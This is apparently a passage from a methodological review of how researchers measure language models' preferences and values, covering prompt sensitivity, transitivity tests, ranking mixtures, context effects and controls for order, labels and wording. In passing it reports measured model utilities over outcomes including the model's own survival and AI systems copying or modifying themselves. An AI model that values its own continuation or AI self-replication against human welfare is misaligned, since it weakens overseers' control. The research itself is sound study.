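Researchers also give language models questionnaires written for people and report which country's values a model shares. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. Country averages tend to lie close together because each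 one covers many people, so a shift can exceed 0.114 without being large. But a researcher who wants to match a model to a country needs the shifts caused by the prompt to be smaller than the differences between countries.

In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term thinking. Changing the number of points on the rating scale never had an effect above 0.09. The 0.77 effect is weaker evidence for the view than it looks, because explaining a decision first may change how a model makes it.

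Khan and colleagues also re-examined the claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked it to compare lives in eleven countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose that option for every pair. When they used a four-point scale without that option, its answers again produced a ranking of countries.

Khan and colleagues infer that such outputs are "largely constructed responses" to the way researchers ask, which is close to the strong thesis that the prompt produces the preference. But the ranking returned when the model had to choose, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues in a different format. GPT-4o may have learned to state that all lives are equal while keeping a lean that appears only in a forced choice, just as an employer who always ticks "no preference" on a form may still keep hiring from the same university. The result does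 show that nobody should describe the forced-choice ranking as the model's considered view. Khan and colleagues caution, however, that their work does not make evaluations of this kind fundamentally invalid.

The most direct test of the weak thesis comes from Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They gave twelve models ten questions on subjects such as religion, abortion and national pride, and measured three kinds of variation for each question. They repeated one prompt with ten random seeds (numbers that fix the random draw), tried 30 wordings, and compared the models' average answers. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

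$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ are the standard deviations of one model's answers across seeds and across wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation between models. Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds and 0.9 across wordings, and the standard deviation between models is 1.0. The ratio is 1.2, so a single answer can't reliably distinguish this model from the average one.

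The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o mini's median ratio was zero. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units on a standard two-dimensional map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

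The ratio is a deliberately harsh test. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, and combining them as independent would give 0.95 in the example above, which passes. The ratio also rises when models agree with one another, even if each one is perfectly steady. The prompts told the models to answer as, for example, "an average human being" or "a world citizen", and these may be different questions. Even so, 42% is a high failure rate for a method researchers use to place models among countries.

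Comparisons between models can be misleading even when every model gets the same prompt. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on different mixtures of opinion texts changed models' agreement with survey statements. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the direction of the change also reversed in most cases. Training may have moved the models towards a place in the list of options instead of towards an opinion.

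### How much the replies recover

The most common reply is that a balanced design cancels position effects. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes showing the options in both orders as standard practice, and doing so would have removed the artefact that Oh and Demberg found. Yin and colleagues object that randomising the order only randomises which option benefits, and that averaging can hide a real preference. They recommend repeating queries at a higher temperature, as Mazeika and colleagues did in their main experiments.

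The evidence is mixed for another reply, that newer models may be less sensitive to order. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites earlier work in which answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini agreed 97% of the time when researchers swapped the options. Huang and colleagues also report that their models' distributions were robust to changes of order. But GPT-4o mini is one of the models that chose colours almost entirely by position. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of pairs, since order matters most when the options are close. Newer models don't clearly do better on close pairs either. Claude 4 Sonnet's position effects were as strong as those of the older models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the first of two baby names. The evidence that size helps is somewhat better. Llama 3.1 70B was much steadier than the smaller models on the moral dilemmas, although GPT-4o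 was noisier than GPT-4o mini on the cultural questions.

The best reply is that an answer can vary with the wording and still have a stable average. London's temperature changes from day to day, but its July average is fairly predictable. *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes that people's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, and few would conclude from this that people have no moral views. A defender of the strong thesis might answer that no model ever chooses without a prompt. That is true, but a preference can be real even if it appears only in response to a prompt, just as sugar is soluble even though it dissolves only in a liquid.

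Average scores are more stable on some tasks than on others. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of each of several tests of values. The scores varied by 9.3% of their mean on a questionnaire that asked models to describe themselves, and by 2.5% when models chose what to do in a scenario. Individual decisions may have changed more, because each score combines many of them. On the cultural map, the general direction also held up across ten models from several countries. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place under the neutral tone landed in the half associated with self-expression, where earlier researchers had also found language models. The wording could still move a particular model by as much as the distance between two nations.

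## The view that preferences are real but several, and depend on context

Some researchers think a language model has several real preferences, and that the context affects which of them decides an answer. Similarly, a travel writer might recommend Naples in a food magazine and Zurich in a guide for nervous travellers. She hasn't contradicted herself, and nobody would average the two articles to find out which city she really prefers.

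If this view is right, averaging over prompts can hide strong preferences that differ between contexts, just as averaging over two frames hides a framing effect. But it is hard to tell a model with several preferences from one that is merely erratic, and social scientists have had the same difficulty with people since the 1960s.

### People who change their answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Converse reported that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times. Coin tosses would have produced 10 in 20. If 6 of every 20 people had fixed opinions and the other 14 guessed, 13 would take the same side both times, because half the guessers would give the same answer twice by chance.

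Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. He doubted that people had coherent beliefs that only looked odd to outsiders, because such beliefs should still have been there two years later. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable than any opinion on policy. The least stable answers were about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, which he thought a typical citizen "will never think about again except when being interviewed".

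Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people's attitudes were stable and that vague questions made them look unstable. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) offered a third explanation. In two interviews about a month apart, interviewers asked Americans about three policies and what came to mind. Roughly 40% of people gave reasons on both sides of an issue within a single interview, and about two-thirds did over the two interviews.

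Zaller and Feldman give the example of a man from an earlier study who thought the rich were mostly undeserving but was angry at people who cheated on welfare. He couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He had opinions, but his answer depended on which one he was thinking about. Zaller and Feldman found tentative evidence that one consideration tends to dominate each answer, and that a different one may dominate the next time.

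### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists proposed that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Position* because developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. An early example is the preference reversal that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described in 1971, in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher number when rating each one. For instance, someone might choose a near-certain $10 over a small chance of $100 but put a higher price on the chance of $100. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5's votes on a tax conflicted with the highest tax it recommended.

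Constructed preferences can still be orderly. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used the term "coherent arbitrariness" for cases where an arbitrary number, or anchor, sets the level of a person's first answer and later answers are consistent with it. For example, a shopper who has just seen the number 50 might value an ordinary bottle of wine at $30 and a better one at $45. If she had seen the number 10, she might have said $12 and $18. Either way, she values the better bottle at one and a half times the price of the ordinary one, but the anchor sets the price level. A language model's answers could likewise be coherent within each prompt but differ between prompts.

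Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes and from measurement artefacts, which are failures of the measuring process. They looked for people who had rated the same exchange with a chatbot more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They found 44 cases, including these:

- One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. They classed this as a non-attitude, because such a reply gives nobody much reason for a preference.
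- Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed this as a constructed preference, because a reader could find the answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on the next.
- A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. They classed this as a measurement artefact, because the person probably hadn't read it carefully the first time.

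They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one real but unsettled opinion. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent ratings they had selected. The classification also depends on the content of the exchanges, because someone who wasn't paying attention could equally have given scores of 87 and 54. Counts of a language model's answers are ambiguous in the same way, so researchers have looked for patterns that a single ranking with noise could not produce.

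### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. Two of the questions had no correct answer. They asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The other two were factual, and asked which of two American cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, under four prompts, and labelled the items with random letters.

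They tested for a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a model picks item $i$ over item $j$. If $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, the property requires that

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

If a language model picks a pun over a riddle 80% of the time and the riddle over a long story 70% of the time, it should pick the pun over the story at least 80% of the time. The gap in utility is larger between the pun and the story than between the pun and the riddle, and a larger gap should make the choice more certain. This holds in any random utility model where the noise is the same for every item.

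Even when answers come from a single ranking, the counts sometimes break the rule by chance, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how far they would fall short of it. They calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' averages into a probability of winning. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve and measured each set's average shortfall from the rule. They used average win rates in place of hidden scores, an approximation they justify for scores that are close together.

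The real answers broke the rule more than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with one prompt and one order at a time, the excess remained significant in all 27 combinations they list, but its size varied greatly. The average shortfall was 0.02 percentage points larger than in the simulations for one Qwen model on city populations, and about 9 points larger for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

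### One ranking can fail the test

The test assumes equal noise for every item, and the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted does not. Suppose a model gives the pun an average score of 2, the riddle 1 and the story 0. Its scores for the pun and the riddle have a standard deviation of 0.5, but it finds the story so puzzling that its score has a standard deviation of 10. The Thurstonian formula then gives:

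$$P(\text{pun beats riddle}) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

$$P(\text{riddle beats story}) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5^2+10^2}}\right) \approx 0.54$$

$$P(\text{pun beats story}) = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{0.5^2+10^2}}\right) \approx 0.58$$

Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 0.92, and this model falls far short even though it has only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues reject the model of Mazeika and colleagues, among others, but their test rules out only a version with equal noise.

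A majority cycle is stronger evidence. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model can produce this, whatever the standard deviations, because in such a model the option with the higher average score always wins more than half the time.

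Even a cycle could result from some kinds of noise, without any change in values. For example, three dice could have the numbers 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Scores with similarly uneven noise could form a cycle in the same way. The GPT-OSS cycle is also one example chosen from 19,600 possible sets of three people. Comparing the number of such cycles with the number expected by chance would be more informative.

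Keeping the order fixed creates another problem, because a model with one ranking and a constant position effect can then produce a cycle. In half of those tests, the item with the lower number on the researchers' list always came first, and in the other half it always came second. Suppose the lower-numbered item comes first, which adds 1 to its score, and three items in list order have scores of 0, 0.75 and 1.5. The first item then beats the second by 0.25 and the second beats the third by 0.25, but the third beats the first by 0.5.

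Pooling both orders removes that effect, and the GPT-OSS cycle comes from pooled data. But the pooled data also combine four prompts, some of which assign the model a role, such as professional comedian, that could change which items it favours. A test that balanced the order within each prompt would deal with both problems.

### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and that one of them decides each answer. They compare the model to a parliament. Suppose the model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

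- pun, riddle, story
- riddle, story, pun
- story, pun, riddle

The pun ranks above the riddle in two of the three rankings, the riddle above the story in two, and the story above the pun in two. The combined results form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent on its own. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785.

The statistical version gives each ranking $k$ a weight $\pi_k$, the share of answers it decides. Within a ranking, item $i$ has a score $\theta_{ik}$. With probability $\alpha_k$, the model ignores the scores and picks at random. The chance that $i$ beats $j$ is then

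$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

The fraction at the end is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model with the same noise for every item. Suppose one ranking has a weight of 70% and a 10% rate of random picks, and scores the pun 2 points above the riddle. The other has a weight of 30% and no random picks, and scores the pun 1 point below the riddle. The pun wins 84% of the time under the first ranking and 27% under the second, or 67% overall.

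To say how many rankings a model needs, the researchers calculate an effective number from the weights:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

Two equal weights give 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4, because the second ranking rarely decides anything. These are the estimates, with a maximum of 5:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
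|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

An asterisk marks an estimate from a fitting procedure that did not converge properly. The highest figures are also doubtful because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

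Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings improved predictions. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted each model to the rest and repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The mixture's components for the moral dilemmas can be easy to interpret. In the public's answers, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, is a ranking that favors protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors protecting doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Different people could hold these two rankings. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking, which resembles the public's largest. The older Gemma 3 12B has two, and neither fits either description.

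### Several rankings of the same facts

The factual tasks help test what the extra rankings mean, because facts such as the population of Denver don't depend on anyone's values. If the extra rankings came from competing values, the models should have needed more of them for jokes and moral dilemmas than for facts. Averaged over the seven models, the effective number of rankings was 2.4 for the two subjective tasks and 2.3 for the two factual ones. Jokes had the lowest average of any task, at 2.0.

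A model's conflicting rankings may reflect confusion rather than competing values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings of 50 cities, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third, and the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and apply the idea of competing values only to the subjective tasks. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on knowing what the questions were about, because the same statistical pattern appears in both kinds of task.

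Denver also resembles the puzzling story in the earlier example, which sometimes scored very high and sometimes very low. A Thurstonian model could describe such a city with one average and a large standard deviation. Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with single rankings that had the same noise for every item, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from items whose scores vary unusually widely. Fitting a Thurstonian model to the same hidden pairs would show how much of the advantage comes from them.

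Failing the transitivity test doesn't mean that it takes several rankings to describe a model's choices. Gemma 4 31B failed the test under every prompt and order on all four tasks, but the mixture assigned it a single ranking on three of them.

Another limitation is that the model answered each comparison separately. The data are win counts for 1,225 pairs, so they can't show whether the runs in which a model preferred the pun to the riddle were also runs in which it preferred the riddle to the story. Zaller and Feldman could follow one person through an interview, but these researchers have to infer whole rankings they never see. They could ask for several choices in one conversation and check whether the answers follow one ranking at a time, though a model might then copy its earlier answers to stay consistent. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings lack independent confirmation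 and that models only behave as if they had them.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Deliberately changing the context provides more direct evidence. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, researchers told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, they asked the question without a writing task. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each could reason for up to 768 tokens in the given setting before choosing A or B.

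In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, mostly from Mazeika and colleagues' list. The outcomes covered money, human lives in seven regions, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. The researchers asked about every pair ten times in each order and fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context.

The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, partly because some outcomes, such as nuclear war, would rank at the bottom of almost any list. On average across the five models, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, but a typical move was only 2.5 places out of 50. World events moved least, by 1.4 places, and animals and human lives moved about twice as far.

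Some of these moves matter. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death when the context was a school essay. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other contexts. Other changes are smaller than they look. For Mistral Small 4, the correlation between two contexts fell to 0.40 on outcomes about the model's own survival, but that group has only four outcomes, so moving one past two others is enough to produce that figure.

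Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across the five contexts than rankings did. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero, calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, and compared the largest rate across the contexts with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest on average across models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sampling noise alone would put this figure above 1, because even five estimates of the same rate would differ. Repeating one context five times would show how large this effect is. Reasoning also affected the figure, which fell from 2.33 to 1.36 for Qwen3 when the model had to answer immediately.

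When the researchers compared lives with money, the ratio varied by a factor of 1.89, and they infer that the monetary value of a life can nearly double between contexts. That would follow only if $2 million were worth twice as much to the model as $1 million. If utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, as in the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to numbers of lives, doubling the utility can take far more than twice the money. The comparison shows that the relative value of lives and money depends on the context, but not how much the dollar value of a life changes.

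A second experiment included a better control. The models compared 15 countries on matters such as which has "better vibes", more beautiful people or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also reworded the prompts, which significantly changed a country's rank in 9% of tests, while changing the context did so in 36%. Context therefore mattered much more than phrasing in this comparison, but the rewording was slight, such as "producing" a news article instead of writing one, and the comparison covered only one model and only countries.

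The changes also went in the same direction in all five models, which would be unlikely if they were random error. On the subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries of the Global North (richer countries such as Switzerland and Japan) an average of 2.7 places above the rest in the neutral condition, but only 0.7 places above them in a vlog. All five models leaned further towards the Global South in vlogs than they did on average, and further towards the Global North in the neutral condition.

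For the 50 outcomes, the neutral condition produced the most unusual rankings after Reddit, so it was not a midpoint between the other contexts. Researchers who ask a question without describing a setting are still measuring the model's behaviour in one particular setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in both experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. This is compatible with the finding that more capable models choose more coherently, because a model can be coherent within each context and still choose differently between them.

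### When a context is a good reason

The changes can follow a pattern without being reasonable, as a preference for whichever option comes first does. A context is a good reason to choose differently only if it changes something relevant to the choice. A vlogger wants places that look lively on camera, so a model may sensibly favour different countries in a vlog and a school essay. But the value of preventing a death doesn't depend on whether someone writes about it on Reddit.

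A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on the context of the question, so the factual questions are a useful check here too. Changing the context significantly altered answers in 31% of comparisons on the two factual traits, life expectancy and democracy, against 40% on the four subjective ones. Some of the effect clearly doesn't reflect preferences, although people can disagree about what makes a country democratic. The subjective answers moved further, however, with the gap between Global North and Global South shifting by an average of 1.9 places on the subjective traits and 0.4 on the factual ones.

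A context can also change whose preference the model expresses. The researchers say they chose writing tasks instead of personas because a task doesn't tell a model whom to act as. But they note that a vlog script requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it. The vlog rankings may therefore be guesses about what a vlogger would like, much as Llama's answers as Joe Biden were guesses about Biden. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* leaves open whether a model's preferences change or only its beliefs about what the user expects. Researchers could test this by asking the model, within the same task, for both its own recommendation and the choice a typical vlogger would make.

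For someone deciding whether to use a model, the cause of a bias may matter less than the setting where the model will be used. A newspaper that wants help with articles should test the model on articles, because an average that includes Reddit posts would be of little use. A context that gives a good reason to choose differently counts as a different question, as defined earlier, and needs its own prompt population.

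When the context gives no reason for a model's choices to differ, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 weighed restraining an AI system against preventing a death, the finding is the difference between contexts.

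## Controls that change only the form of the question

Researchers use changes of order, labels and wording as controls because these changes give the model no reason to choose differently. Typing Margaret's name before Olivia's is one such change, whereas asking for help with a vlog may give the model a reason. If a bias persists after one of these changes, the changed feature did not produce it. Each control tests only one or two rival explanations, so a bias that persists under one control may disappear under another.

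### Swapping the order

Showing a pair in both orders reveals the size of the position effect only if the researcher keeps the two counts separate.

Suppose a model picks option X 80% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The odds on X are then 4 to 1 in one order and 2 to 3 in the other, and the natural logarithms of those odds are 1.39 and −0.41. These are the sums $c + f$ and $c - f$ from the earlier log-odds formula, with $c$ for content and $f$ for position:

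$$c + f = 1.39 \qquad c - f = -0.41$$

Half the sum of the two equations gives a content effect of 0.49, and half their difference gives a position effect of 0.90. On its own, the content effect would lead the model to choose X about 62% of the time.

The plain average of 80% and 40% is 60%, which is how often X wins if a coin toss decides the order. If order had no effect, X would win 62% of the time. The two figures differ because the same shift in log odds changes a percentage more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Starting from 62%, a shift of 0.90 towards X adds 18 percentage points, and the same shift away from X subtracts 22.

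The average alone doesn't show how large the position effect is. These three invented models all have an average of 60%:

| X wins when first | X wins when second | First option wins | Content effect | Position effect | X with position removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 62% |
| 98% | 22% | 88% | 1.31 | 2.58 | 79% |

The model in the top row ignores order. The one in the bottom row usually picks whichever option comes first, and the average understates how much that model favours X. A researcher who randomises the order without recording it can't tell these models apart, so papers should report the figure for each order.

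Two percentages always fit two effects exactly, so the researcher can't use them to check whether the formula is wrong for this pair. The result also applies only to this pair. The method fails if the model picks the first option every time, because the odds are then infinite and the content effect could have any value. If that happens, the researcher can ask again at a higher temperature, as Yin and colleagues did.

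### Changing the labels

In most experiments the first option is also labelled A, so swapping the order moves X from A to B as well as from first to second. The position effect of 0.90 could therefore reflect a bias towards the first position, the letter A, or both.

Separating the label effect from the position effect takes four versions of the question, with X in each position under each label. If the log odds of choosing X are on average 1.0 higher when X is labeled A than when it is labeled B, the label effect is half of that, or 0.5. The remaining 0.4 of the combined 0.9 effect is due to position.

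Listing B above A looks strange, and Oh and Demberg suspected that it confused their models. Chawla and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling the options with random letters. A model may still choose some letters more often than others, but over many prompts this adds noise without biasing the results toward either option. Words are riskier labels than letters. "Red" and "Blue", for example, have political associations in the United States and could affect a choice between two policies.

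Another solution is to drop the labels and have the model write out the option it chooses. This removes any bias towards a particular letter but could introduce one towards options that are short or begin with a common word.

### Averaging over several forms of a question

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) provide an early example of averaging over phrasings in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 680 moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother to die, and 687 easy cases, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian.

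They used three templates, called A/B, Repeat and Compare, and presented the two actions in both orders, which made six forms of each question. For each dilemma they drew ten answers per form at a temperature of 1, then averaged the six results with equal weights. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) takes the same kind of average.

This average is a behavioural prior over a population of six prompts. Scherrer and colleagues point out that the analyst has to choose how to weight the prompts, because it is hard to know how typical users ask.

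Comparing a model's choices under each form of the question also separates two kinds of even split. One model might choose each action half the time under every form, which looks like indecision. Another might always choose the first action under three forms and always choose the second under the other three. It also averages 50%, but its choice is fixed within each form and changes between forms.

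To tell the two models apart, they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two actions it runs from 0, when the answer is certain, to 1, when the split is even. The entropy of the average answer is the sum of two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} H(p_z) + D$$

Here $p_z$ is the model's split under form $z$, $\bar p$ is the average split, and $n$ is the number of forms. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each form. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the split varies across forms, and the consistency score is $1 - D$. An undecided model has an average uncertainty of 1 and a $D$ of 0, and an inconsistent one has the reverse.

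In the order-swap example, with X at 80% and 40%, the total is 0.97. Uncertainty accounts for 0.85 and disagreement for only 0.12, even though swapping the order moved the answer by 40 percentage points. Both the measure and the 0.6 threshold that Scherrer and colleagues set for consistency are lenient. On a single dilemma, a model could pass while choosing an action 94% of the time under half of the question forms and 26% under the other half.

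Most models showed no clear preference in the dilemmas. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, usually favored one action by around 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favor the same actions, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two of them. Each average gave equal weight to both orders of the actions, so a shared tendency to pick the first one can't explain this agreement. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models similar leanings. In the easy cases, three small OpenAI models strongly favored one action under each form of the question, but which action they favored changed with the form.

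These models are now outdated, and the three templates, all in English and written by hand, cover few of the ways people ask questions. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, Scherrer and colleagues entered 50% for that form, which makes a refusal look like indifference.

### Allowing "no preference"

Offering "no preference" as an answer lets an indifferent model avoid choosing out of a habit that can be mistaken for a preference. But a model that does have a preference may also choose this answer, as GPT-4o may have done when comparing nationalities in a study by Khan and colleagues.

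The best approach is to ask the question both with and without an option to decline, and report both results. If a model usually declines when it can, and its forced choices split evenly, indifference is a good explanation. If the forced choices split 95 to 5 instead, the model has a lean that it doesn't express when it can decline.

Adding an option can also change how often a model chooses the others. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, added "Don't know" to survey questions that already had a middle option. In surveys of people, this change leads some of those without an opinion to switch from the middle option to "Don't know". GPT-3.5 Turbo instead chose the middle option about 12 percentage points more often.

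### Null pairs and minimal pairs

A null pair gives the model no reason to prefer either option. In the simplest version the options are identical, such as Olivia and Olivia, so any preference must come from position or labels. Null pairs can also test the analysis. Suppose a researcher tags the two Olivias to tell them apart, balances their order and tests for a preference at the usual 5% significance level. About five in every 100 null pairs should appear to show one by chance. If thirty do, something in the procedure is producing false preferences.

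Made-up words are less reliable as null options, because a model may favour certain sounds or spellings. Equivalent options, such as two cheques for the same amount from different banks, have a similar weakness if the model favours one of the banks. And because position effects vary with the subject, researchers can't simply subtract the effect measured with null pairs from results for names or films.

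Minimal pairs address a different problem, which is that two options often differ in several ways at once. Olivia and Margaret differ in popularity, but also in length, sound and the likely age of the person, and a model that prefers Olivia could be responding to any of these. In a minimal pair, the researcher changes only one feature, for example by using two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name.

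In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models to choose between films from a list of 200. The models chose films that critics admire but few people have seen over box-office hits without critical standing in 66% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model.

But the two groups of 80 films also differed in age and language. Of the acclaimed films, 46 came out before 1980 and only 12 were in English. Of the hits, 61 came out in 2000 or later and 69 were in English. The models could have been choosing old or foreign films. Jee and Shaw adjusted for each film's era, its IMDb viewer rating and the number of people who had rated it there, but not for its language. The gap between the groups fell from 0.97 to 0.70 standard deviations of the models' preference scores, so these factors explain some of the gap but not most of it.

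A minimal pair could avoid this by describing the same invented film twice, once as a critics' favourite and once as a box-office hit. The models might still infer other differences from the word "critics", such as a slower plot. Each pair also shows the effect of acclaim only for the film it describes, so the researcher would need many invented films.

### When the bias is itself a difference in wording

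Averaging over wordings doesn't work when a study measures the difference between two wordings, so researchers need another control. People are more likely to agree with a view when an interviewer begins "Wouldn't you agree that…?" than to pick the same view from a neutral list. If a model's answers shift in the same direction, the model may share this tendency, or its answers may shift whenever anything in the prompt changes.

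Tjuatja and colleagues designed a control to distinguish these explanations. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys and rewrote them to produce five biases known from research on people. They also added typos, swapped letters and scrambled words to the original questions ("Do you thnik that pvarite citziens…"), which people can usually read past. They then tested whether each shift in the answers differed from zero, using 50 answers per question from nine models at a temperature of 1.

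The comparison that matters is between the two shifts:

$$\text{effect specific to the bias} = \Delta_{\text{rewording}} - \Delta_{\text{damage}}$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading question increased agreement by 5.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence of a humanlike tendency to agree, because scrambling the letters reduced agreement by 23 points according to the paper's chart, or 29 according to its appendix. A model that unstable could easily shift by 5.5 points for reasons unrelated to the leading phrase.

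The control gave a clearer result with Llama 2 70B. Adding or removing the middle option of a scale changed the share of milder answers by 12 points, while each kind of damage changed it by less than one point. The shift was specific to the rewording, but part of it was automatic, because answers that would have gone to the middle option must go to another when it is removed.

All nine models' answers changed significantly in response to at least some of the damage. The Llama 2 models trained on human ratings were less sensitive to the biased rewordings than the base versions, but generally more sensitive to the damage. These 2023 results are weak evidence about current models, but the design is still worth copying, with three improvements.

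- Tjuatja and colleagues tested each shift against zero. If the rewording has a significant effect and the typos don't, the two effects may still be about the same size. Subtracting one shift from the other for each question, and testing the difference, would settle this.
- They averaged shifts that could be positive or negative. If typos raise the answer by 20 points on half of the questions and lower it by 20 on the rest, the average is zero even though no single answer is stable. The typical size of a shift should therefore appear next to its average.
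- Damage to the spelling can't expose a lean towards "Yes". People are often more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, and the researchers tested for this too. Both versions had "Yes" as option A. A model that always chose A would allow everything in one version and forbid everything in the other, which would look like an enormous effect of the word "forbid". Llama 2 7B had a shift of 60 points in this direction, and reversing "Yes" and "No" within each version would show how much of it came from the word.

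The largest later test of this kind has no equivalent control. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, including framing and anchoring. It used 220 scenarios, and each had 25 versions with different jobs, objects and numbers. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with a bias.

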